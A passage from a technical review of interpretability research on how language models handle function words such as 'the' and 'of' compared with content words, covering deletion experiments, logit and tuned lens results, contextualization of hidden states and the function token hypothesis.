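Links between content words rank highest, but links involving determiners and prepositions also match well above chance. PMI explains much of the ranking but not all of it, since verbs and their objects match often despite a low PMI.

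### Stopwords in newer models

More recent deletion experiments seem to show that function words matter a great deal. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted words or punctuation from the questions and texts of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. They deleted stopwords (common words such as *the* and *and*), punctuation, or only the articles *a*, *an* and *the*. In another condition, GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation it judged unnecessary for the meaning.

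| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | No stopwords | No punctuation | No articles | GPT-4o's selection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 | 0.347 | 0.391 | 0.386 | 0.377 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 0.423 | 0.359 | 0.411 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 0.430 | 0.365 | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.403 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.346 |
| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.420 | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
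| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 0.373 | 0.324 | 0.322 | 0.368 | 0.312 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 0.388 | 0.331 | 0.359 | 0.389 | 0.360 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.366 | 0.326 | 0.333 | 0.348 | 0.308 |

Deleting stopwords lowers scores substantially. Llama-3-8B, which the positional-bias paper also tested, falls from 0.430 to 0.365 on MMLU. Guessing among four answers would score 0.25, so the model loses more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Deleting articles lowers its MMLU score by only 0.015 and doesn't change its BABILong score.

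The difference between the two conditions matters because stopword lists contain much more than articles. They usually include *not*, and a question without *not* may have a different correct answer. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) found that removing the words on three standard lists, which had 198 to 326 words each, also made classifiers of legal texts slightly worse, though those classifiers counted short word sequences and did not use a language model.

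Razzhigaev and colleagues argue that models store information about the context in these seemingly minor tokens. The losses after GPT-4o's deletions fit that explanation, since the deleted words were supposed to be unnecessary. But the models could also have done worse because the remaining text was unusual. On BABILong, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse after GPT-4o's selective deletions than after all stopwords were deleted. Either GPT-4o removed something important or differences of one or two percentage points on this benchmark are mostly noise.

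The experiment also doesn't compare deleting function words with deleting the same number of content words or randomly chosen words. It shows that models need function words to answer questions well, but not that they need them as much as nouns and verbs. The result is therefore consistent with content words scoring higher.

### Early layers or the whole model

Of the attribution results, the whole-model ranking in the fMRI study is closest to these deletion experiments, because it scores each word's influence on the output without splitting it by layer. Content-word categories had a higher median score than function-word categories in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2. The gradient-based scores in that study are vector norms, which can't be negative, so cancellation can't explain the difference. But word length becomes a bigger concern, because each additional token in a word adds a positive amount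 to the word's score.

The ranking only partly fits the deletion results. Adpositions ranked last, as expected if distant function words contribute little, but the deletion experiments don't explain why interjections ranked first. Oh and Schuler found only a weak correlation between their importance measure and two kinds of gradient scores, so a high gradient score for interjections may not mean that removing them would change the prediction much.

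The evidence supports one part of the early-layer effect, that content words some distance back contribute more to a model's predictions than function words do. The evidence is weaker for nearby words. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* did not delete any of the five nearest tokens, which would be half of a ten-word window, and Oh and Schuler's results show that a determiner or preposition is often among the most important words for the noun it belongs to. None of the deletion experiments measures how much of the early-layer gap comes from token counts, embedding lengths or the baseline.

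There is also no evidence that the early layers are responsible. Conductance at the input is identical to integrated gradients for the whole model, and the two are still similar in the lowest layers. Suppose the first five layers of a model only copied their input. Each slot in those layers would then have the same score as its word has for the whole model. If the later layers relied mostly on nouns and verbs, content words would outscore function words in all five layers, even though those layers had not processed any words.

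## Function words are predicted earlier

In the attribution experiments, content words that the model has already read score higher in early layers. When a model is predicting the next word, however, function words tend to appear in earlier layers than content words. Researchers see this by decoding the intermediate hidden states one position before the predicted word. In the example sentence, they decode the prediction of *the* at *on*.

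### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

A model converts its last hidden state into logits by normalizing it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. Since every layer adds its output to the existing vector, one can write the final logits at position $i$ starting from any layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{logits}_i = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_i^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big(a_i^{k}+m_i^{k}\big)\Big).$$

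The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, simply drops the sum over the remaining layers:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^{\ell}) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{\ell}).$$

This needs no training, but it assumes that the later layers add nothing on average and that all layers represent information in the same way. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that both assumptions can fail. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranks the input token first in more than half of the layers, so at *on* it would return *on*. It also favors some tokens systematically. Belrose and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical:

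$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution was about 4 to 5 bits away from the final layer's. By comparison, the average outputs of two different models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

The tuned lens corrects the hidden state before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h_i^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}h_i^{\ell}+b_{\ell}).$$

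Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Training adjusts them to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, while the model stays fixed. The lens therefore learns to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

A trained lens could pick up information that the model never uses. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens and erased them from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens correlated at 0.89 with its influence on the model's output. This is good evidence that the lens relies on much of the same information as the model, at least in that layer. The model's prediction may still change in later layers, however. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that the logit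 lens ranks first at layer 10.

### Layer 5 and layer 20

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to compare parts of speech in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points and had each model predict the next word, using 100,000 passages for each combination of model and part of speech. A tagger labeled the predicted word's part of speech. They then recorded the first layer at which the predicted token reached rank 1, meaning no other token had a higher probability.

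In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average. Adpositions and punctuation also reached it early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did not reach it until about layer 20. The revised version of March 2026 also compares the top-ranked token at layer 10 with the final prediction. The two matched almost twice as often when the final prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

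The only function words here are determiners and adpositions, so the result may not extend to pronouns, auxiliaries and conjunctions.

### When the default guess happens to be right

The main objection comes from the same paper, in which Gupta and colleagues sorted the top-ranked tokens at each layer by their frequency in Wikipedia. At Pythia-6.9B's first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with about 33% of its final predictions. In Llama3-8B, the figures were about 57% and 30%. Almost 80% of Pythia's first-layer guesses from those ten tokens had changed by the final layer.

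How the lens is trained explains why a layer with little information produces such guesses. Suppose a hidden state contained no information about the next word. The lens would minimize its KL divergence by always returning the average of the model's final distributions. If *the* has an average probability of 5% and every other token has less, *the* would rank first every time, although it would be right only about one time in twenty. In those cases, *the* would appear to have been predicted at layer 1. *Door* would never rank first at such a layer, however easy it was to predict from the context.

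Some of the early success of determiners must come from the first layer's tendency to guess frequent tokens. Pythia's percentages allow a rough estimate of how much. Out of 100 predictions, the first layer guesses one of the ten most frequent tokens in about 75, and about 15 of those guesses match the final prediction. Since about 33 of the 100 final predictions are top-ten tokens, the first layer already matches nearly half of them.

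Always guessing the same token, regardless of context, would be right 20% of the time only if that token made up a fifth of all final predictions, and *the* makes up only 4 to 5% of the corpus. So even the first layer must use some context, probably the word at the current position. *The* is a much better guess after *on* than in general. The layer may have learned that a preposition takes a noun phrase, or only that *on the* is a common pair of words, and we can't tell which from the ranks.

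### Two replies to the objection

One reply is to use a stricter measure than the first appearance. In their revision, Gupta and colleagues also plot the last layer at which the predicted token crosses each rank threshold. For rank 1, the token stays in first place after this layer, so a guess that disappears and later returns counts as settled only when it returns for good.

This corrects for unstable guesses but not for the head start. Suppose a model predicts *the* by default at every position, and useful context reaches the last position only at layer 15. If the context favors *door*, *door* moves into first place at layer 15 and stays there, but if the context favors *the*, *the* has been in first place since layer 1. The information arrived at the same layer in both cases, yet *the* settles fourteen layers earlier by either measure. The match rate at layer 10 has the same problem.

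The lens might also explain the result, because KL training gives frequent tokens more influence and the lens might have learned to decode only those well. Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B and reduced the contribution of *the* to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, roughly to the level of a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. *The* was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers, far ahead of tokens from that frequency range.

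They also found that the tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability in intermediate layers as the model does at the end. The lens therefore doesn't inflate those probabilities on average, but an uninformed lens would give the same result, because it returns exactly that average. The excess of frequent words appears when one looks only at the top-ranked token, because a token that leads by a fraction of a percentage point then counts as much as one that is nearly certain.

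Both checks support the finding that early layers favor frequent tokens, but they don't show that function words have an advantage beyond their frequency. If anything, they make the frequency explanation more credible, because they suggest that the bias toward frequent words isn't just an artifact of training the lens. The retraining changed the weight of only one token, though, so it can't rule out a training effect for the others.

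The pattern changes with the logit lens, where tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode those layers, but the tuned lenses they used for their main results have a weakness too. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes the released lenses as severely undertrained. A lens that extracts too little from an early layer would predict frequent words too often, which would exaggerate the gap between determiners and nouns.

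### Frequency without grammar

A cleaner test would change a word's frequency without changing its grammatical role. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes close with a copying task that has no grammar. The input contains a sequence such as *A B C D* and later repeats *A B C*, and the model has to predict *D*. The paper tests five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on sequences filled with tokens from four frequency bands.

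Predictions of rare tokens converged at 0.78 to 0.90 of the models' depth, and those of frequent tokens at 0.61 to 0.72. Rare tokens also converged later under the tuned lens. Frequency alone can therefore produce a difference in depth, even without nouns or determiners.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that do the copying. They found different sets of connections for different frequency bands, but a set found with rare tokens also worked for frequent tokens, and vice versa. They found no reliable evidence that the models used different computations for rare and frequent tokens. So when one kind of word settles several layers after another, we can't conclude that the model processes it differently.

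*Sparse or Dense?* (2026) reports a related effect outside the copying task: predicting rarer tokens involves denser computation, meaning that more of the network takes part.

Frequency can't be the only factor, though. Gupta and colleagues recognized that it could explain their part-of-speech result, so they turned to factual questions whose answers span several tokens, such as *New York City*. When Pythia-6.9B answered correctly with three tokens, the first reached rank 1 around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has generated *New York*, *City* is easy to predict, even though it's a noun and much less frequent than *the*. The experiment didn't match the tokens for frequency, but a steady drop of this size suggests that models also predict a word in earlier layers when the context makes it obvious.

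Function words are also easier to predict. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) checked whether each token in human-written text was among the ten most probable according to three GPT-2 models. It found that 42.4% of content-word tokens fell outside the top ten, compared with 12.0% of function-word tokens. Determiners and nouns thus differ in frequency, predictability and grammar, and comparing their average depths does not separate the effects of these differences.

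### Equally predictable words

Riccio and Maturo removed one of these differences by comparing words that were equally predictable at the output. They used eight collections of English text from reading experiments and ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. With the tuned lens, they calculated the surprisal of the word that actually came next, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, at every layer. If $s_\ell$ is the surprisal after layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers, the word's resolution depth is

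$$D = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} v_\ell\,|s_\ell-s_{\ell-1}|}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|s_\ell-s_{\ell-1}|}, \qquad v_\ell = \frac{\ell-\tfrac12}{L}.$$

This is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change. It is close to 0 if all the change happens in the early layers and close to 1 if it all happens in the last layers.

Among words with similar final surprisal, those that resolved late were more often function words than those that resolved early. This held in 60 of the 80 combinations of text collection and model, and the median share of function words was 55% for late-resolving words and 50% for early-resolving ones. The late-resolving words were also more frequent in 65 combinations and shorter in 74. The difference in word class is small, but its direction is opposite to that of Gupta and colleagues' result.

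Part of the reversal may come from the new measure. Here are two words with invented surprisals, in bits, in a four-layer model:

| Next word | Before layer 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| *door* | 13 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 |

Both words end with a probability of one half. *The* starts at 1/16, which could rank first when the model has little information, so by rank it would count as an early prediction. But its surprisal changes only in the last two layers, so it resolves late. *Door* starts much lower, and most of its drop in surprisal happens early, although it can't rank first until near the end. A frequent word's surprisal has less far to fall, so any late change has more weight in $D$.

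The result counts against the idea that early settling is simply a property of function words, though it doesn't prove that function words need more layers than equally predictable nouns. Riccio and Maturo suggest that a word resolves late when its prediction depends on the wider context and not only on the neighboring words. When GPT-2 XL processed news articles, the most common late-resolving words of middling surprisal included *and*, *in* and *a*, while *have*, *is* and *was* were common among the early ones. *The* appears in both groups. After *on*, a determiner may be the obvious continuation, whereas after a complete noun phrase the model has to choose between *and*, *in* and a full stop.

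### A smaller gap in a newer model

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, ran a similar comparison on GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers. It used the logit lens on 2,500 sentences and tracked the rank of the actual next word. A word counted as settled at the first layer where its rank stayed exactly the same for five layers in a row.

In Qwen3-0.6B, conjunctions settled at layer 22 on average, determiners and prepositions at 25, nouns and verbs at 27, and proper nouns at 28. The order resembles Gupta and colleagues' result, but determiners settled only two layers before nouns, compared with about fifteen in theirs. Auxiliaries settled at layer 27, the same layer as nouns and verbs, so the pattern may not hold for all function words.

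Rathi's procedure makes these figures hard to compare with the others. Because the logit lens is unreliable before layer 10, the averages leave out every token that settled before then. This removes the early predictions that Gupta and colleagues found. Tokens that never settled count as settling at the last layer. A word to which the model assigns a low probability might move from rank 4,312 to 4,290 to 4,301, and so never meet the criterion. Verbs did not reach rank 1 at any layer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 32.6% for determiners. The late average for verbs may therefore mostly reflect how often the model failed to predict them.

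Predictions in larger recent models also appear to settle late under the logit lens. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, studied six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B. In five of them, more than half of the generated tokens settled only in the top quarter of the layers. Layer 5 is therefore best understood as the point where determiners tend to first appear under the tuned lens in two particular models, not as the depth by which models in general have finished predicting function words.

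### Why both findings can be true

The lens decodes only the last position, while the attribution scores cover every position in the window. When the model is about to predict *door*, the last position contains little information from *names* in the lowest layers, so the lens can only return a word that is common in general or common after *the*.

Decoding the slot of *names* wouldn't reveal that word's contribution either. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) notes that the logit lens mostly reveals a position's own next-token prediction and can miss content that the position holds for later positions. So at layer 3, the slot of *names* may contribute strongly to the logit of *door* even though *door* appears in no lens reading. The lens can return *door* once attention has moved the information from *names* into the last slot.

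The two findings may have a common cause. Because *the* is used so widely, it is a weak clue to the next noun, and a model can often guess it from the previous word alone. Both effects would then follow from frequency and wide use, even if no layer specializes in function words.

Researchers could test the connection by grouping the attribution windows by the word being predicted. When the model is about to produce *the* after *names on*, the preposition *on* may well contribute more than *names*, even in the early layers. If so, the early advantage of content words would depend on the word being predicted, which can't be seen in the published averages because they pool all windows.

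## What the slots of function words come to hold

*The* has almost no descriptive meaning, so any information about doors or names in its hidden state must come from other words. Attention adds this information at every layer. By layer 20, the slot of *the* may hold more information from other words than from *the* itself. Conductance scores slots rather than input words, so a high score for *the* at that depth may reflect *names* or *write*.

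### How other words get into a slot

Attention combines vectors from several positions by adding them up. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, write its output at position $i$ as a sum with one term for each position $j$ that it can reach:

$$a_i = b + \sum_j F_i(x_j).$$

Here $F_i(x_j)$ is the vector from position $j$ after the layer has transformed it and multiplied it by the attention weight, and $b$ is a constant. The length of $F_i(x_j)$ measures how much position $j$ adds.

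The additions build up quickly. If a slot kept 90% of its content at each layer, as in the imaginary twelve-layer model above, only 12% of the content at *the* would still come from that word after twenty layers. The real proportion varies with the layer and the word.

The MLP can't bring in new words, but it can change the proportions of the mixture. The word that contributes most to a slot before the MLP may not be the one that contributes most afterwards. Kobayashi and colleagues measured such changes by ranking the contributions before and after each component and subtracting the rank correlation from 1. For the MLP, the average change per layer was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The MLPs tended to strengthen links between the pieces of a word and between the words of a fixed expression, but the residual connections and normalization steps around them partly cancelled these effects.

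### Hidden states that change with the sentence

If a slot takes in a lot of context, its hidden state should differ from sentence to sentence. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer. For a word $w$ that occurs in $n$ contexts, one compares its hidden states two at a time. Its self-similarity at layer $\ell$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

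$$\mathrm{sim}_\ell(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\frac{h^\ell_{(j)}\cdot h^\ell_{(k)}}{\|h^\ell_{(j)}\|\,\|h^\ell_{(k)}\|},$$

where $h^\ell_{(j)}$ is the word's hidden state in context $j$.

A value of 1 means context doesn't change the vector's direction. The raw value can be misleadingly high, however, because all the hidden states in a layer may point in similar directions. In GPT-2's last layer, even two randomly chosen words have a cosine similarity of nearly 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity between random words at the same layer.

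Words such as *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the lowest self-similarity scores in every layer of all three models. These words have few dictionary senses, so Ethayarajh concluded that self-similarity depends more on the variety of contexts a word appears in than on the number of its meanings.

That explanation also points to a weakness in the comparison. *The* occurs in sentences on every subject, while a noun like *dog* occurs mostly in sentences about dogs. The hidden states of *dog* might be more alike because the sentences it occurs in are more alike. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by putting 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates. They tested ten models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

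Cho and colleagues compared words by how much information they carry on their own, not by word class. They inserted each of 800 words into 150 question templates, such as one about the word's gender, and measured how far the model's answer moved from its average answer over all the words. Rare words and words with a specific reference, such as *Newton*, moved the answers most. The less information a word carried, the more its hidden state varied across the templates. The result also held among words with the same number of tokens.

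More variation in a slot doesn't necessarily mean that it has taken in more from other words. Suppose two words have starting vectors of length 2 and 1, and in each of two sentences, context adds a vector of length 1 to each word, at right angles to everything else. The first word's hidden states in the two sentences then have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the second word's have 0.5, though both words received equal amounts of context. If function words have short vectors, as in some models, this could explain part of their variation. The consequence for attribution is the same either way, because it depends on the proportion of the slot that comes from other words.

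A function word's slot takes in more information from words that match it grammatically or in reference. Cho and colleagues ran short sequences such as *Newton, he*, took the hidden state of the second word, inserted it into a run where that word stood alone, and measured how much the model's answers changed. The answers changed more for *he* than for *she* after male names, more for *who* than for *which* after animate nouns, and more for *are* than for *is* after plural nouns.

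### Reconstructing the text from a single slot

Variation shows that context has changed a hidden state, but not what one can recover from it. Razzhigaev and colleagues, whose deletion experiments appear above, also tried to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states at one position. They combined the states from all layers into a single vector and trained a copy of the model to generate the earlier words from it. The score for position $i$ is

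$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the combined vector. A low score means that the vector contains a lot of recoverable context.

Determiners and punctuation had the lowest scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Prepositions also scored low, while nouns had some of the highest scores. All of these models are decoders, so the result can't depend on later words. In *names on the door*, the slot of *the* gives better access to *names on* than a typical noun's slot gives to the words before it.

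Frequency may again contribute, because the reconstruction model had thousands of hidden states at *the* and at commas to learn from during training, and far fewer at any particular noun. The score also pools all layers, so it can't show at which layer the information arrives.

### Dimensions and neighbors

Vallisa and colleagues followed the change layer by layer in two encoders (ModernBERT and bigbird-roberta-large) and two decoders (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B). They used 539 English documents averaging about 1,200 words and calculated two measures for each part of speech.

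The first is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a set of points can vary. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to specify a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Hidden states have thousands of entries but usually vary in far fewer independent ways.

To estimate the dimension around a token, one counts its neighbors within some radius and again within a smaller radius. On a flat sheet, halving the radius leaves a quarter of the neighbors, and in a solid it leaves an eighth. If $k_B$ and $k_A$ are the average counts for the larger and smaller radius, and $\tau$ is the ratio of the radii, then

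$$d = \frac{\log(k_A/k_B)}{\log \tau}.$$

If $\tau = 1/2$ and one neighbor in sixteen remains, $d$ is 4. Vallisa and colleagues counted neighbors of every part of speech but averaged only over the tokens of one category, such as determiners. A high value for determiners means that the hidden states around them vary in many independent ways.

The second measure, information imbalance, shows whether a token keeps the same neighbors from one layer to another. For each token $i$, one finds its nearest neighbor $j^A(i)$ at layer $A$ and looks up that neighbor's rank $r^B$ among all $N$ tokens at layer $B$. For a part of speech with a set of tokens $S$, the average is

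$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{r^B\big(i,j^A(i)\big)}{N/2}.$$

An imbalance near 0 means that nearest neighbors in one layer are still close in the other, and a value near 1 means that the two layers' neighborhoods are unrelated. In the lowest layers, the nearest neighbor of *the* is probably another determiner. If a noun such as *door* takes its place in a later layer, the imbalance rises.

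Vallisa and colleagues summarize the dimension results by saying that function words expand earlier than content words and collapse sooner. The individual models are less uniform:

| Model | Type | How intrinsic dimension changes |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | encoder | Function words reach a broad plateau in the middle layers before content words peak; determiners drop sharply at layer 16 |
| bigbird-roberta-large | encoder | Determiners, pronouns and proper nouns decline over the first half of the network, then share a peak with the other categories at layer 13 |
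| Gemma-2-2B | decoder | Function words, verbs and adverbs peak at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13; nouns and adjectives peak later |
| Llama-3.2-3B | decoder | Adpositions peak at layer 4; pronouns, determiners and adverbs at layer 9; all categories at layer 15; pronouns and determiners again at layer 19 |

ModernBERT fits the summary best. In BigBird, determiners and pronouns start by contracting, which Vallisa and colleagues attribute to the model's different training. In Gemma, verbs and adverbs behave like function words, so the division there isn't between content and function words. The late peak for pronouns and determiners in Llama is also hard to reconcile with an early collapse. In all four models, the differences between parts of speech narrow in the last layers.

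The proposed explanation is that a determiner can enter many grammatical constructions, so its representation first expands to accommodate them and then contracts once the model has identified the noun it belongs to. Vallisa and colleagues use the same idea to explain why function words keep more of their original neighbors than other words do in encoders, but fewer in the middle layers of decoders. They argue that a determiner in an encoder has access to its noun from the start, whereas in a decoder the relation can form only after the model has processed the noun.

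The argument about decoders has a gap, because a change in the neighborhood of *the* doesn't show that its slot contains the actual noun. In a decoder, that slot receives nothing from a later noun at any layer. Its neighborhood can still change because earlier words alter its hidden state, because the slot starts to encode a prediction of the noun, or because the slot of *door* takes in information from *the* and moves closer to it.

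### Telling the classes apart by geometry

Vallisa and colleagues also tested whether the two measures are enough to identify a word's class. They took 10,000 random tokens, recorded each token's dimension and neighbor ranks at every layer, and trained a logistic regression on these numbers. They did not give the classifier the word or its vector.

| Features from | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four models | 0.878 | 0.830 |
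| ModernBERT | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| bigbird-roberta-large | 0.811 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.799 | 0.725 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.804 | 0.710 |
| All four models, each token's features shuffled | 0.593 | 0.389 |

F1 combines precision (how many of the tokens labeled as function words really are function words) with recall (how many of the function words the classifier finds). The paper's text gives F1 as 0.878, but the results table shows that 0.878 is the accuracy. Distinguishing seven parts of speech was harder, with an accuracy of 0.529 compared with 0.171 for shuffled features.

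Vallisa and colleagues conclude that geometry encodes a word's grammatical role independently of the word's identity. Repetition could explain some of this result more simply. A document of 750 words contains thirty or more copies of *the*, which all start from the same vector. In the lowest layers, each copy so has many very close neighbors, while a noun that occurs once has none. A classifier could use this difference to separate frequent words from rare ones without any information about grammar. Testing the classifier on function words and nouns that occur equally often in a document would show how much of its accuracy remains.

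### Function words that reveal a medical specialty

A separate test gives clearer evidence of what the slots contain. Vallisa and colleagues used 928 abstracts of medical papers. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 labeled each abstract with one of 15 specialties, and a clinician checked the labels. The largest group, oncology, had 144 abstracts, so always guessing oncology would be right about 16% of the time.

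For each abstract and layer, they averaged the hidden states of the content words and, separately, those of the determiners, pronouns and adpositions. They then trained a classifier to predict the abstract's specialty from one of these averages. *The* and *of* occur in abstracts from every specialty, so their averaged vectors should be of little use for this prediction until they contain information from other words.

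The content words identified the specialty well from the earliest layers, where the function words were far less accurate. Around layer 19, accuracy rose for both groups in both models, but much more steeply for function words, which became nearly as accurate as content words. In ModernBERT, the gap narrowed at the layers where determiners moved away from their original neighbors.

The test used only encoders. In a decoder, a function word can take in information from the words before it but not from those after it, and in English the phrase it introduces usually comes after. A lower score for function words in a decoder could therefore reflect word order rather than how readily their slots take in information.

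This is good evidence that function-word slots in encoders come to hold information about the topic, but it doesn't show where each slot's information came from. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that a function word acquires meaning from the phrase it governs, so that *the* in *the tumor* would take it from *tumor*. But *the* could equally have taken in general information from the whole abstract, and an average over all function words can't distinguish between these explanations. They also found that accuracy was higher at layers where intrinsic dimension was lower, especially for function words. Since both change with depth, this correlation alone doesn't show that they have a common cause.

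For attribution scores, where a slot's information came from matters less than the fact that the slot holds it. If the slot of *the* contributes to predicting *chemotherapy* at layer 19, it may do so because it holds information from *tumor*.

### The function token hypothesis

A slot may hold information that the model never uses. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, make the stronger claim that function words are central to how a model retrieves and learns information. Their function token hypothesis has two parts:

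- When a model generates text, its hidden states at function tokens bring back the features of the context that are most useful for predicting the next token.
- During training, the task of predicting a content token after a function token drives the model to learn new features.

A feature here is a direction in the hidden state that tends to correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Russia. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

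Zhang and colleagues use an unusual definition of "function tokens": the most frequent tokens that together cover 40% of the text. These 122 tokens include *the*, *of* and *and*, but also punctuation, digits, *people*, *time* and *said*. The hypothesis is therefore about frequent tokens, most of which happen to be function words or punctuation.

For the first part, Zhang and colleagues ran about five million tokens through Gemma2-9B and decomposed the hidden states at three layers, using a dictionary of about a million features. They then built a graph that links a token to a feature if the feature was active at that token at least once. A few tokens were enough to reach most features:

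| Tokens included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| Full stop and comma | 32% | 62% | 50% |
| Full stop, comma and *the* | 37% | 67% | 55% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 49% | 76% | 68% |

The graph has a serious flaw: it counts each link once, however often it occurs, which favors frequent tokens. Suppose a feature is active at one position in 10,000, regardless of the token there. A token with 150,000 occurrences would almost certainly be linked to it, while a token with 100 occurrences would have a 1% chance. Frequent tokens would therefore be linked to most features in the dictionary even if their hidden states had no special role. A fair comparison would use the same number of occurrences for every token.

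The difference between layers is more informative, because the tokens and their frequencies are the same in each column. Coverage by the ten tokens rises from 49% at layer 9 to 76% at layer 20, as we would expect if their slots held more varied context by then. But the autoencoders for the two layers might also activate different numbers of features per token, which would affect the comparison. Most of the coverage comes from punctuation. At layer 20, *the* adds less than five percentage points to the coverage of the full stop and comma.

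Zhang and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B to name the capital of Russia in Chinese. Features for Russia and for speaking Chinese became active at those words and again at later tokens such as *the*, a colon and a newline. When they added the Russia feature to the final newline of another prompt, which asked for a university, the model's answer changed to Moscow State University.

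This shows that the feature influences the answer, but not that the newline has a special role. The final newline is the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts its first word, so changing the hidden state there should affect the answer whatever the token is. Separating the two explanations would require adding the feature at both function and content tokens in the middle of a prompt.

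### Which predictions are hard during training

For the second part of the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch, a two-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters and a 32-layer model with 8 billion. They divided the next-token predictions into four groups and reported the loss in each:

| Current token | Next token | Loss, 1.5B model | Loss, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Function | 1.90 | 1.64 |
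| Function | Function | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Content | Content | 3.69 | 3.08 |
| Function | Content | 4.88 | 4.27 |

Both models learned to predict function tokens first. Predicting a content token after a function token remained the hardest task throughout training, and Zhang and colleagues infer that this task dominates learning. To reduce its loss on this task, a model would have to make useful context available at the function token.

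The reasoning is plausible, because many nouns can follow *on the* and only the wider context can narrow them down. The loss figures support it less strongly than they seem to, because every token outside the 122 most frequent counts as content, including the second half of a split word. That half is often easy to guess from the first, which lowers the loss for content tokens that follow content tokens.

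A group with a high average loss also doesn't necessarily account for most of the total loss, which depends on how often the group occurs. Content tokens make up 60% of the text. If 25% of all predictions were of a content token after a function token, the remaining 35% would be of a content token after another content token. In the 8B model, the two groups would then contribute about equally to the total loss.

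The autoencoders found more features in the smaller model as training progressed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the same task. However, they also lowered the autoencoders' sparsity penalty from 10 to 4 to 2.5 over the three stages they compared, so that each autoencoder reconstructed the hidden states about equally well. A lower penalty allows more features to be active, so it may account for some of the increase.

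Yang and colleagues tested the role of function words in training more directly, by training small models on altered English and evaluating them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models trained on natural text did best and also developed attention heads that specialize in function words. Models trained without function words did worst. These results support the idea that models learn from function words, but they concern grammar and don't show whether the slots of function words hold useful context.

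### Replacing function words

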